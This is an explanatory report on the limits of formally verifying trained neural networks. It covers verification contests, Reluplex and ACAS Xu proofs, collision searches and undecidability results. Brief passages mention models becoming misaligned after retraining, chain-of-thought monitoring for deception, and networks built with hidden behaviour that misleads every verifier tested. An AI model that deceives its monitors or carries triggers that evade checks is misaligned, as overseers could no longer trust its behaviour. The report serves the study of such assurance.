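# Can the behaviour of trained neural networks be verified, and can emergent behaviour be ruled out?

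## What it means to verify a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers use such functions to recognise images, steer vehicles and, in large language models, write text and computer code. Developers set the parameters through a training procedure rather than by hand, and then have to find out how the resulting function behaves.

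Verification is the most demanding way to find out how a system behaves. It means showing that the system meets a specification, an exact statement of the property it must have, on every input the claim covers. Computer scientists have long done this successfully for conventional software. For neural networks it "remains an open problem", according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verification tools.

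### How training produces behaviour

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a grid of weights A, adds another list b and passes the result through a simple function f, so its output is f(Ax + b). That output becomes the next layer's input. A common choice for f is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

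*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two tiny networks. Each takes two numbers, runs them through three ReLU units and returns one number, and each has nine weights. In the first, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and a line of algebra shows that it returns the larger input, because max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂ is the maximum of x₁ and x₂. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and what it computes is much less clear. It comes close to the maximum on some inputs, returning 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, but it returns 0.07 for −5 and −3. Its output can never be below 0.07, because its last layer multiplies three non-negative numbers by positive weights, adds them up and then adds 0.07. Checking those three weights and the added constant therefore reveals an error that the first three tests miss.

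Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and training sets them all in the same way. The training program runs the network on an example and computes a number, the loss L, that measures how wrong the output was. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters and η for the step size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers repeat this over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound to get a general-purpose "base model". Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is given to the output, not to the computation that produced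 it, and two networks that earn the same scores may behave quite differently on inputs that nobody scored.

A building inspector can check a bridge against its drawings, but a trained network has no equivalent. "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge," OpenAI wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). A developer can publish a document about how a model ought to behave, and many people find such documents useful, but it describes what the developer hopes the parameters will produce and is not a plan from which they were built.

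### Proof, inspection, testing and monitoring

A developer can try to prove from a network's parameters that a property holds for every input in some set. Another option is mechanistic interpretability, which means inspecting the network's internals to work out which computations it performs. OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights were zero, then looked for the part that closes a string in Python code with the right quotation mark, single or double. The researchers found a handful of connections that detect which mark opened the string and copy it to the end. These connections could do this task with the rest of the model removed, and the model failed at it when they were deleted. This is about as good as an explanation of a network gets, but it covers only one behaviour of a model much smaller than the leading ones.

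Proof and inspection are white-box methods because they need access to the parameters. Testing is usually black-box. Before release, testers feed the system chosen inputs and examine its outputs. Monitoring happens while the system is in use, and may track its outputs, its internal activity or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In 2025, OpenAI found that current chains of thought were informative about deception, but called full reliance on them "a brittle strategy" that might break down over time. Monitoring also cannot guarantee what the system will do. At best, it catches a failure early enough for someone to stop it.

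Inspecting a trained network is easy to confuse with proving something about its behaviour, because both involve examining its internals. But an explanation of how a network closes quotations may not rule out a second mechanism that takes over on unusual inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups interpretability and verification tools together as ways to get "more rigorous assurance", and adds that current methods rely on assumptions and rarely perform competitively in practice.

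### Four claims about one assistant

Suppose a charity puts a language model on its website to answer questions from the public. The model can search the charity's database, which includes donor records that it must not disclose. The director asks whether the model is safe to leave running. She could get four answers, each a stronger claim than the last.

The weakest claim is that nobody saw a failure. Staff may have used the assistant for two weeks without noticing a leak, but they may never have asked it about donors.

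Next, the assistant passed its test suite. A tester wrote 3,000 prompts designed to extract a record, and none succeeded. This adds evidence, because the tester was deliberately looking for failures and others can repeat the test. But language models commonly pick their words partly at random, so the result strictly covers only those 3,000 runs, not other prompts or even repeat runs of the same ones.

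A stronger claim to make to the director is that failures will be rare in use. This predicts how the system will respond to prompts that nobody has typed yet, so it needs an assumption about where those prompts will come from. If the 3,000 test prompts, none of which caused a leak, were a random sample of what the public will ask, the tester could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one conversation in a thousand will leak. (At a rate of one in a thousand, the chance of 3,000 conversations without a leak is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.) A charity with 20,000 conversations a year could still have about twenty leaks a year. The sample would also stop being representative if a journalist started asking about the donors, or if the charity opened a page in another language. Researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the inputs a system receives in use differ from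 those it was trained or tested on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evaluation gap" for abilities, where results before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice because tests miss the complexity of real tasks.

The strongest claim verification could establish is that failure is impossible. Ruling out a behaviour means claiming this for every prompt, of any length and in any language, including prompts written by someone who has studied the model for months. A single failure, such as a leaked record, would refute the claim, but no number of conversations without one can prove it.

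The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) gave the classic statement of this asymmetry in *Notes on Structured Programming*, writing that tests of a program serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. At some tens of microseconds each, testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible share of them in its lifetime, but its users still needed every one to be correct, because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. The charity is in the same position with its prompts.

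The remark slightly overstates the problem. Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that a tester can try every case when there are few inputs, and that passing a test proves there is no bug for the input tested. Trying every case is rarely feasible for language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word-pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten pieces.

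*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a simple example. A system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The example defines the system as acceptable if its threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore acceptable and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. Someone who can read the threshold can tell the two systems apart immediately, while a tester who sends no number from that range cannot, however many tests they run.

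Dijkstra reached much the same conclusion. He argued that one could not convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, so one had to take its structure into account, and programmers had a duty to write programs whose structure made this possible. The analogy with software fails here because gradient descent lowers the loss without favouring a structure that people can follow, unless developers add a constraint, as OpenAI did with its sparse models.

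### Specifications and the tools that check them

Even with full access to the weights, verifying a network requires a precise definition of correct behaviour. Bollig gives the example of an image classifier that should recognise dogs as dogs. Verifying it would require a mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and someone who could write that definition would probably not need the network. The donor assistant has a milder version of this problem. A rule against printing a donor's name next to an amount is easy to write down, but it doesn't cover answers that identify the donor indirectly, such as one saying that the largest gift came from the only dentist in a named village.

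Researchers verify properties they can state. Many take the form used in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), where the output f(x) must lie in a set D_out whenever the input x lies in a set D_in. Robustness, the best-known case, requires every image within a small distance ε of a given image to get the same label. Bollig also states a fairness property, under which two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender must get the same decision. These are all statements that begin "for all inputs". No checker can determine whether they capture what people wanted from the system.

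In the contest that Ladner and colleagues ran, each task consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A tool may prove that the property holds, produce a counterexample, or give up. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, giving up earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the reported counterexample and accept it only if it does violate the property.

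The scoring reflects the distinction between soundness and completeness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines both for a checker that can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The checker is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property to be true. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues note that a search for counterexamples is also complete if it answers "true" whenever it finds none, because a true property has no counterexamples. Such a search is not sound, because it can miss counterexamples that exist, and treating a passed test suite as proof of safety is unsound for the same reason.

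Bollig's readable network shows how a sound checker can be incomplete. The network returns the larger of its two inputs, so if both lie between 0 and 1, its output never exceeds 1. A simple checker tracks only the range of each unit. The unit that computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and the unit that passes on x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and the remaining unit stays at zero. Adding these ranges, the checker concludes that the output lies between 0 and 2. It can certify "never above 2", but it must answer "unknown" to "never above 1", because the ranges don't show that x₂ appears in both units and cancels out. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, describes this "don't know" state as a consequence of such over-approximation.

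Treating x₁ > x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂ as separate cases gives the exact answer. But each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that networks with more than a few million neurons are still hard to verify.

A sound proof about a network may still not apply to the running system, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that is triggered by such differences in order or precision, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. The networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the result does not show that ordinary proofs are usually wrong about the running system. But a proof that some behaviour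 is impossible applies to that system only if it accounts for the system's actual arithmetic.

### Three senses of emergent behaviour

Much of the worry about trained networks concerns behaviour that nobody specified because nobody expected it. Such behaviour is usually called "emergent", but *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) points out that the term has no single accepted definition. In this report, emergent behaviour means behaviour of a trained system that nobody intended and nobody predicted from the system's parts, its training data or smaller versions of it. This definition covers three quite different things.

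Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that the most common definition in language model research counts an ability as emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They give the example of three-digit addition, where accuracy rose from 1 per cent in a model with 6 billion parameters to 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Researchers still dispute how many such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring. Krakauer and colleagues object separately that a surprising jump alone is not emergence in the scientific sense, which requires a new and simpler level of description, in the way that fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules. If networks had such a level, it would greatly help verification, because a checker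 could perhaps work at that level without examining individual weights.

Retraining a finished model on one narrow kind of task can also change its behaviour on subjects the new data didn't cover. Sometimes the model becomes misaligned, meaning it has aims or dispositions that its developers did not intend.

Finally, behaviour can arise among interacting agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "emergent" only for behaviour that a system of interacting parts shows but none of its parts shows when viewed individually.

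Growth, retraining and interaction each cause a different problem for verification. A proof about a small model does not carry over to a larger one, because it covers only one set of parameters. Retraining changes the parameters, so earlier certificates no longer apply, and tests limited to the subject of the retraining may miss changes in other behaviour. When agents interact, even a correct proof about each agent can fail to apply if the other agents produce inputs that violate its assumptions.

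"No emergent behaviour" cannot serve as a specification as it stands, because it does not define which outputs count as emergent. In principle, a specification could instead list everything the system may do, which would exclude all other behaviour, including behaviour its author did not foresee. A list of prohibitions would exclude only what its author thought of. A list of permitted behaviour is easy to write for a network with a few possible outputs, but it is hard to see what it would contain for an assistant that holds open conversations.

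## An aircraft collision-avoidance network that was checked by proof

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has only five outputs, so people can write down much of what it should do. When another aircraft (the "intruder") comes near, the system advises its own aircraft (the "ownship") how to turn. It can output "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed, or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

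The developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained neural networks that reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. These networks were an early prototype, but as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out, a wrong advisory could direct a pilot towards the intruding aircraft.

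Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a bad advisory between the simulated cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore tried to prove properties of the networks for whole ranges of encounters.

### Ten properties of 45 networks

The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers:

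- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

Each network has about 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLUs in six layers. It scores each of the five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

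One of the properties, φ₃, requires that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. In symbols:

If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five.

These conditions cover infinitely many encounters, so no test suite could try them all. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, proved φ₃ for all 42 networks they checked it on in about eight hours, or 11 minutes per network.

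Another property, φ₈, applies to a single network, the one for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until the loss of vertical separation. It requires the network either to repeat "weak left" or to output "clear of conflict":

If 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, and both speeds lie between 600 and 1200, then "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

This turned out to be false. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input on which the network gave different advice from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

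Katz and colleagues checked 171 network-property pairs across all ten properties. Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. The hardest proof took 50 hours. One of the timeouts was on a property that covered the network's whole input range and forbade strong turns at large vertical separation.

Of the 36 refutations, 35 concerned one property, φ₂, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues later decided that these violations were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The refutations were correct, but the property was stricter than it needed to be, which can happen even with only five inputs and five outputs.

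### Splitting a network into linear pieces

To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds.

A toy network with two ReLUs shows what makes this hard. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 3. Interval bounds, which track only the range of each unit, are too loose here, as they were for Bollig's readable network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and the bounds show only that y is at most 4. But the two ReLUs can't both output 2, because the first would need x₂ = 1 and the second x₂ = −1.

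The alternative is to split the problem according to whether each ReLU is active (passing its input on) or inactive (outputting zero). Within each case the network is just a linear formula:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ | 2 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

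The true maximum is therefore 2, and "y is at most 3" is proved.

Finding the maximum of a linear formula under linear conditions is easy, and computers have done it for decades with the simplex algorithm. But each ReLU can double the number of cases to check. Ten ReLUs give up to 1,024 cases, and the 300 in an ACAS Xu network give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every network.

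Reluplex often avoids this by postponing the splits. It extends the simplex algorithm so that a ReLU's input and output may temporarily be inconsistent. The program repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units, which often shows whether another ReLU must be active or inactive without splitting on it. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled the rest. In the φ₃ proofs, the nested splits went only about 22 levels deep on average.

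### Better bounds and fewer splits

Today's leading tools try to avoid splits by starting with tighter bounds. α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), which won the verification contest in 2025 and 2026, replaces fixed ranges with linear inequalities in terms of the inputs.

In the toy network, each ReLU receives a number z between −2 and 2. Over that range, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. Using this line for both ReLUs gives

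y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which interval bounds had no way to notice, and the property follows without any split.

A stricter property, such as "y is at most 2.5", still needs splitting, which the tool does by branch-and-bound. It splits on one ReLU, computes new bounds for each half, and splits again only where the bound is still too weak. If the first ReLU is inactive, y is at most 2 and that half is finished. If it is active, the bound is still 3, so the tool splits on the second ReLU and gets a bound of 2 in both cases. It has examined three pieces instead of four. The saving is small here, but in a large network a good early bound can eliminate a great many cases.

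The α and β in the tool's name are numbers that it adjusts to tighten its bounds. A network with more layers also needs lower bounds on its ReLUs, since a later layer may multiply a ReLU's output by a negative weight. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(z), but the choice of α affects how tight the final bound is. In the toy network, α = ½ for both ReLUs gives y ≥ −1, while α = 0 gives the exact minimum, 0. The tool searches for good values by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good weights. The β values account for the conditions that a split creates, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.

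The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how many ReLUs the bounds leave undecided, not just on the size of the network. One set of tasks in the 2026 contest shows this with ReluSplitter, a program that takes a network and produces another that gives the same output for every input but has more undecided ReLUs and is harder to verify.

### How far the tools have come

The contest, VNN-COMP, groups its tasks into benchmarks and normally allows six hours for each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first of seven ranked tools that year. The main track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track had 9.

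In 2026 there were thirteen tools, and the main track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks. These are some of them, with sizes and limits from Ladner and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property to prove | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 116 seconds |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class | 20 seconds |
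| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | An image keeps its label if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | An image keeps its label under small pixel changes | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | An image keeps its label when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change | 20 minutes on average |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to Vibecheck, with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. ACAS Xu illustrates the change in expectations since 2017. Katz and colleagues spent hours or days on some of its properties, while the contest now gives each tool under two minutes.

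The 94 per cent doesn't measure the share of useful properties that the tools can settle, because researchers propose the tasks with these tools in mind and the participants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main track. Many of the tasks are also fairly easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, settled 1,551 of them.

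A harder benchmark uses six image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per classifier. It timed out on about 5 per cent of the 60,000 tasks, and on 14 per cent of those for the worst network. That network labelled 85 per cent of its test images correctly, but only 60 per cent were both correctly labelled and provably robust to pixel changes of 2/255. When the researchers trained the same design to withstand changes of 8/255, its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 58 per cent. Developers can make a network easier to verify, but at present this may make it less accurate.

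Size is a further obstacle. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, compares the contest's networks, which mostly have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, with language models that can have hundreds of billions. Even in the safeNLP benchmark, which deals with sentences, a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The tools check only the small classifier that reads the list and prove nothing about the language model.

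### Proofs about small changes

Most of the properties in the contest concern small changes around one known input. A proof that a photograph keeps its label when every pixel changes slightly gives no guarantee about another photograph, even one of the same object. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera movement allowed can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Researchers choose such properties partly because they are easy to state, and small regions also leave fewer ReLUs undecided.

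Katz and colleagues tried a more general version, which requires that any two nearby inputs anywhere in the input space produce similar outputs. To check this, Reluplex has to analyse two copies of the network at once, with twice as many ReLUs, and it succeeded only on small networks. The ten ACAS Xu properties fall between the two versions in generality. They cover wide ranges of encounters, which is practical because the network has only five inputs, each with a clear physical meaning.

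### Real numbers and rounded arithmetic

Rounding causes two separate problems for these proofs.

The first problem is that rounding errors can make the verifier wrong. Reluplex used ordinary double-precision arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues said this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness, so their 130 proofs are valid only if rounding did not affect the outcome. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find inputs that violated robustness claims made by a complete verifier.

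The second problem remains even if the verifier is perfect, because the deployed network also rounds its calculations. Szász and colleagues note that the order in which a computer adds numbers can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs it handles at once, and can even vary between runs. They suggest that a sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly. That looks feasible for a small network on dedicated aircraft hardware, but much harder for a model that runs on many kinds of processor in several data centres.

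Rounding has also made the contest harder to judge. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the conditions, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the conditions exactly and ran every counterexample in the same software environment. If the output then misses its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in these borderline cases still depends on the software used.

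The verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The organisers hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Collisions with verified networks

Even a flawless proof of φ₃ would not show that ACAS Xu prevents collisions. The property covers two aircraft flying at each other from 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, with a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. They would meet in less than a second, in which a strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees. If they are at the same altitude, the network is right not to output "clear of conflict", but its advice comes far too late to prevent a collision.

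Checking whether the advice prevents collisions requires following it over time, as the aircraft turns, the positions change and the networks issue new advice every second. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, using a simple model of how the two aircraft move. Their assumptions favoured the system: the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the ownship followed every advisory immediately.

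Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all such situations into about 1.3 million small regions. For each region, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this step, going back one second at a time. If they reached a point where the aircraft were still more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's operating range, they had found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

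To make the search manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. They then replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the collisions still happened.

Some of these may be hard to avoid. In one, a slow ownship starts turning as soon as a fast intruder comes within range but can't get out of the way in time. In a more worrying case, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks command a turn back into it. Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by whether they reduce the total number of near-collisions, but a system could do that and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

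Ordinary testing would have given weaker evidence of the danger. Bak and Tran also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes and gradually lost their separation, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The simulations missed the more extreme cases. At equal altitude, they found no collision with an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

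Bak and Tran eventually proved that the version of the system with rounded inputs avoids every collision in their model if the ownship flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not extend to the original networks or to an intruder that turns. With the ownship at 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a collision.

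## Theorems that no general checker can exist, and what they leave open

Each ACAS Xu proof concerned one property of one network. A far more useful tool would take any AI system and a definition of acceptable behaviour, and report correctly whether the system meets it. Agarwal argues that if the definition covers an unlimited range of inputs, no such tool can be sound and complete and also run in time polynomial in the number of parameters.

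A checker can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. Reluplex is sound and complete but can take exponential time. Interval bounds are sound and fast but often return "unknown". A checker that approves every system is complete and fast but useless, because it also approves faulty ones.

Agarwal argues that it is impossible to have all three, using Rice's theorem, the difficulty of checking ReLU networks and the limits of finite observation. Each argument relies on a premise that real systems or real checkers may not satisfy.

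### Rice's theorem

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about computer programs in general. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. "Never prints a donor's name" is such a property, but "has fewer than 1,000 lines" isn't, because that depends on how the code is written.

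The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm solves it for every program. If one did, someone could write a program that ran the algorithm on its own code and then did the opposite of what the algorithm predicted.

Now suppose that somebody had a perfect leak checker. To find out whether some program P halts, they could write a new program with two steps:

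1. Run P without printing anything.
2. If P stops, print a donor's name.

The new program leaks a name if and only if P halts. The leak checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. The same argument works for any other non-trivial semantic property.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version of Rice's theorem for the actions a program takes while it runs. Rice's original theorem concerns the result a program returns, but a program can do harm without ever returning one. Their version also shows that we can confirm a program is harmful by running it until the harmful action occurs, but that no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program, because a program that has done nothing wrong so far may still do so later.

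### The transformers it covers

Agarwal can apply Rice's theorem only to language models that are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation that an ordinary program could with unlimited memory. Some idealised versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, are Turing-complete. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) recounts that Pérez and colleagues proved this in 2021 for transformers that generate text step by step. Later researchers reduced the numerical precision required, first to an amount that grows with the logarithm of the input length and running time, and then to a constant.

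Even so, either the precision of the numbers inside the model or the length of the lists that hold them had to grow with the input. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, removed that requirement. Their transformer has a fixed number of parameters, each with fixed precision, and it can imitate any program as long as its context window, the stretch of recent text it can read, is long enough. The window works as a queue. At each step the model reads the oldest symbol and adds a new one at the end, and the oldest drops out, so the text serves as the program's memory. Li and Wang also prove the converse, that a window of length s gives the model no more power than a computer with memory proportional to s.

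Deployed models have fixed context windows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces and a window of 100,000 pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible windows. If a model always picks the most likely next piece, then after that many steps it must have either stopped or returned to an earlier window, in which case it will repeat itself forever. Whether it halts is therefore decidable, but checking could take far too many steps to be practical. Agarwal concedes in a remark that models with fixed windows and finite precision are not strictly Turing-complete, and that for them the argument has to rest on NP-hardness.

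Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) worked out in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* how much such limits help. They studied encoders, which read a text and accept or reject it, and asked whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. Most verification questions involve this one. For example, to verify that an encoder never accepts a badly formed message, a checker must establish that no text is both badly formed and accepted.

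For a class of idealised encoders, the question is undecidable, even if the precision grows only logarithmically with the text's length. It becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length, or if the encoder calculates with a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. But Sälzer and colleagues also prove that the fixed-bit problem is NEXPTIME-hard in general, so provably no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time.

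### Logic puzzles as ReLU networks

Agarwal cites the proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if its proposed solutions can be checked quickly and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. The argument assumes, as most computer scientists do, that no such fast method exists.

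The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A "3SAT" puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for its variables satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give this example:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

In this encoding, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the values of the three conditions, so it outputs 3 exactly when all of them hold. If X₀ and X₂ are 1 and the others are 0, the second condition fails and the output is 2. Changing X₂ to 0 makes the output 3.

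A proof that the output never reaches 3 would show that the puzzle has no solution, and a counterexample would be a solution. A verifier that was sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, the alternatives in each condition add up to 1.5, so every condition counts as satisfied, even in a puzzle with no solution. Katz and colleagues had added a component to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange found that it let them through. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only if x is 0 or 1, and required it to equal zero for every input. They also repaired a gap elsewhere in the proof, and the conclusion still holds.

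Sälzer and Lange show that the difficulty persists even in networks with a single hidden layer and one output. In deeper networks, it persists even when every weight is either zero, a single fixed positive value or a single fixed negative value. It disappears if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because a checker then has only a limited number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs to go through.

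All this concerns the worst case: any fast method must fail on some networks, but the ones in the proof are puzzles encoded as networks, which nobody would train for a practical purpose. Reluplex finished most of its proofs about the ACAS Xu networks, even though each network has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. A checker need not visit a network's linear pieces one at a time. In the toy network of the previous section, a single linear bound covered all four cases. Agarwal adds that the number of pieces can grow faster than any polynomial and infers that the computation needed for checking must grow with it, but this doesn't follow. The theorem doesn't help determine whether large trained networks resemble the ACAS Xu networks or the puzzles, which is an empirical question.

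### Finitely many queries

The remaining argument is that a fast checker has time to run a system on only finitely many inputs, and two systems can agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. If only one of them is acceptable, the checker will still give both the same verdict, so it will either approve an unacceptable system, which makes it unsound, or reject an acceptable one, which makes it incomplete.

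Agarwal quantifies this for the threshold example, in which a system is acceptable if its threshold is at most 0.05. A checker that tries n inputs divides the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, and at least one gap is 1/(n + 1) wide or wider. If the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable thresholds lies in the middle of that gap, a sound checker must reject every acceptable system whose threshold is in the lower half. With nine inputs at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, it can't approve any acceptable system.

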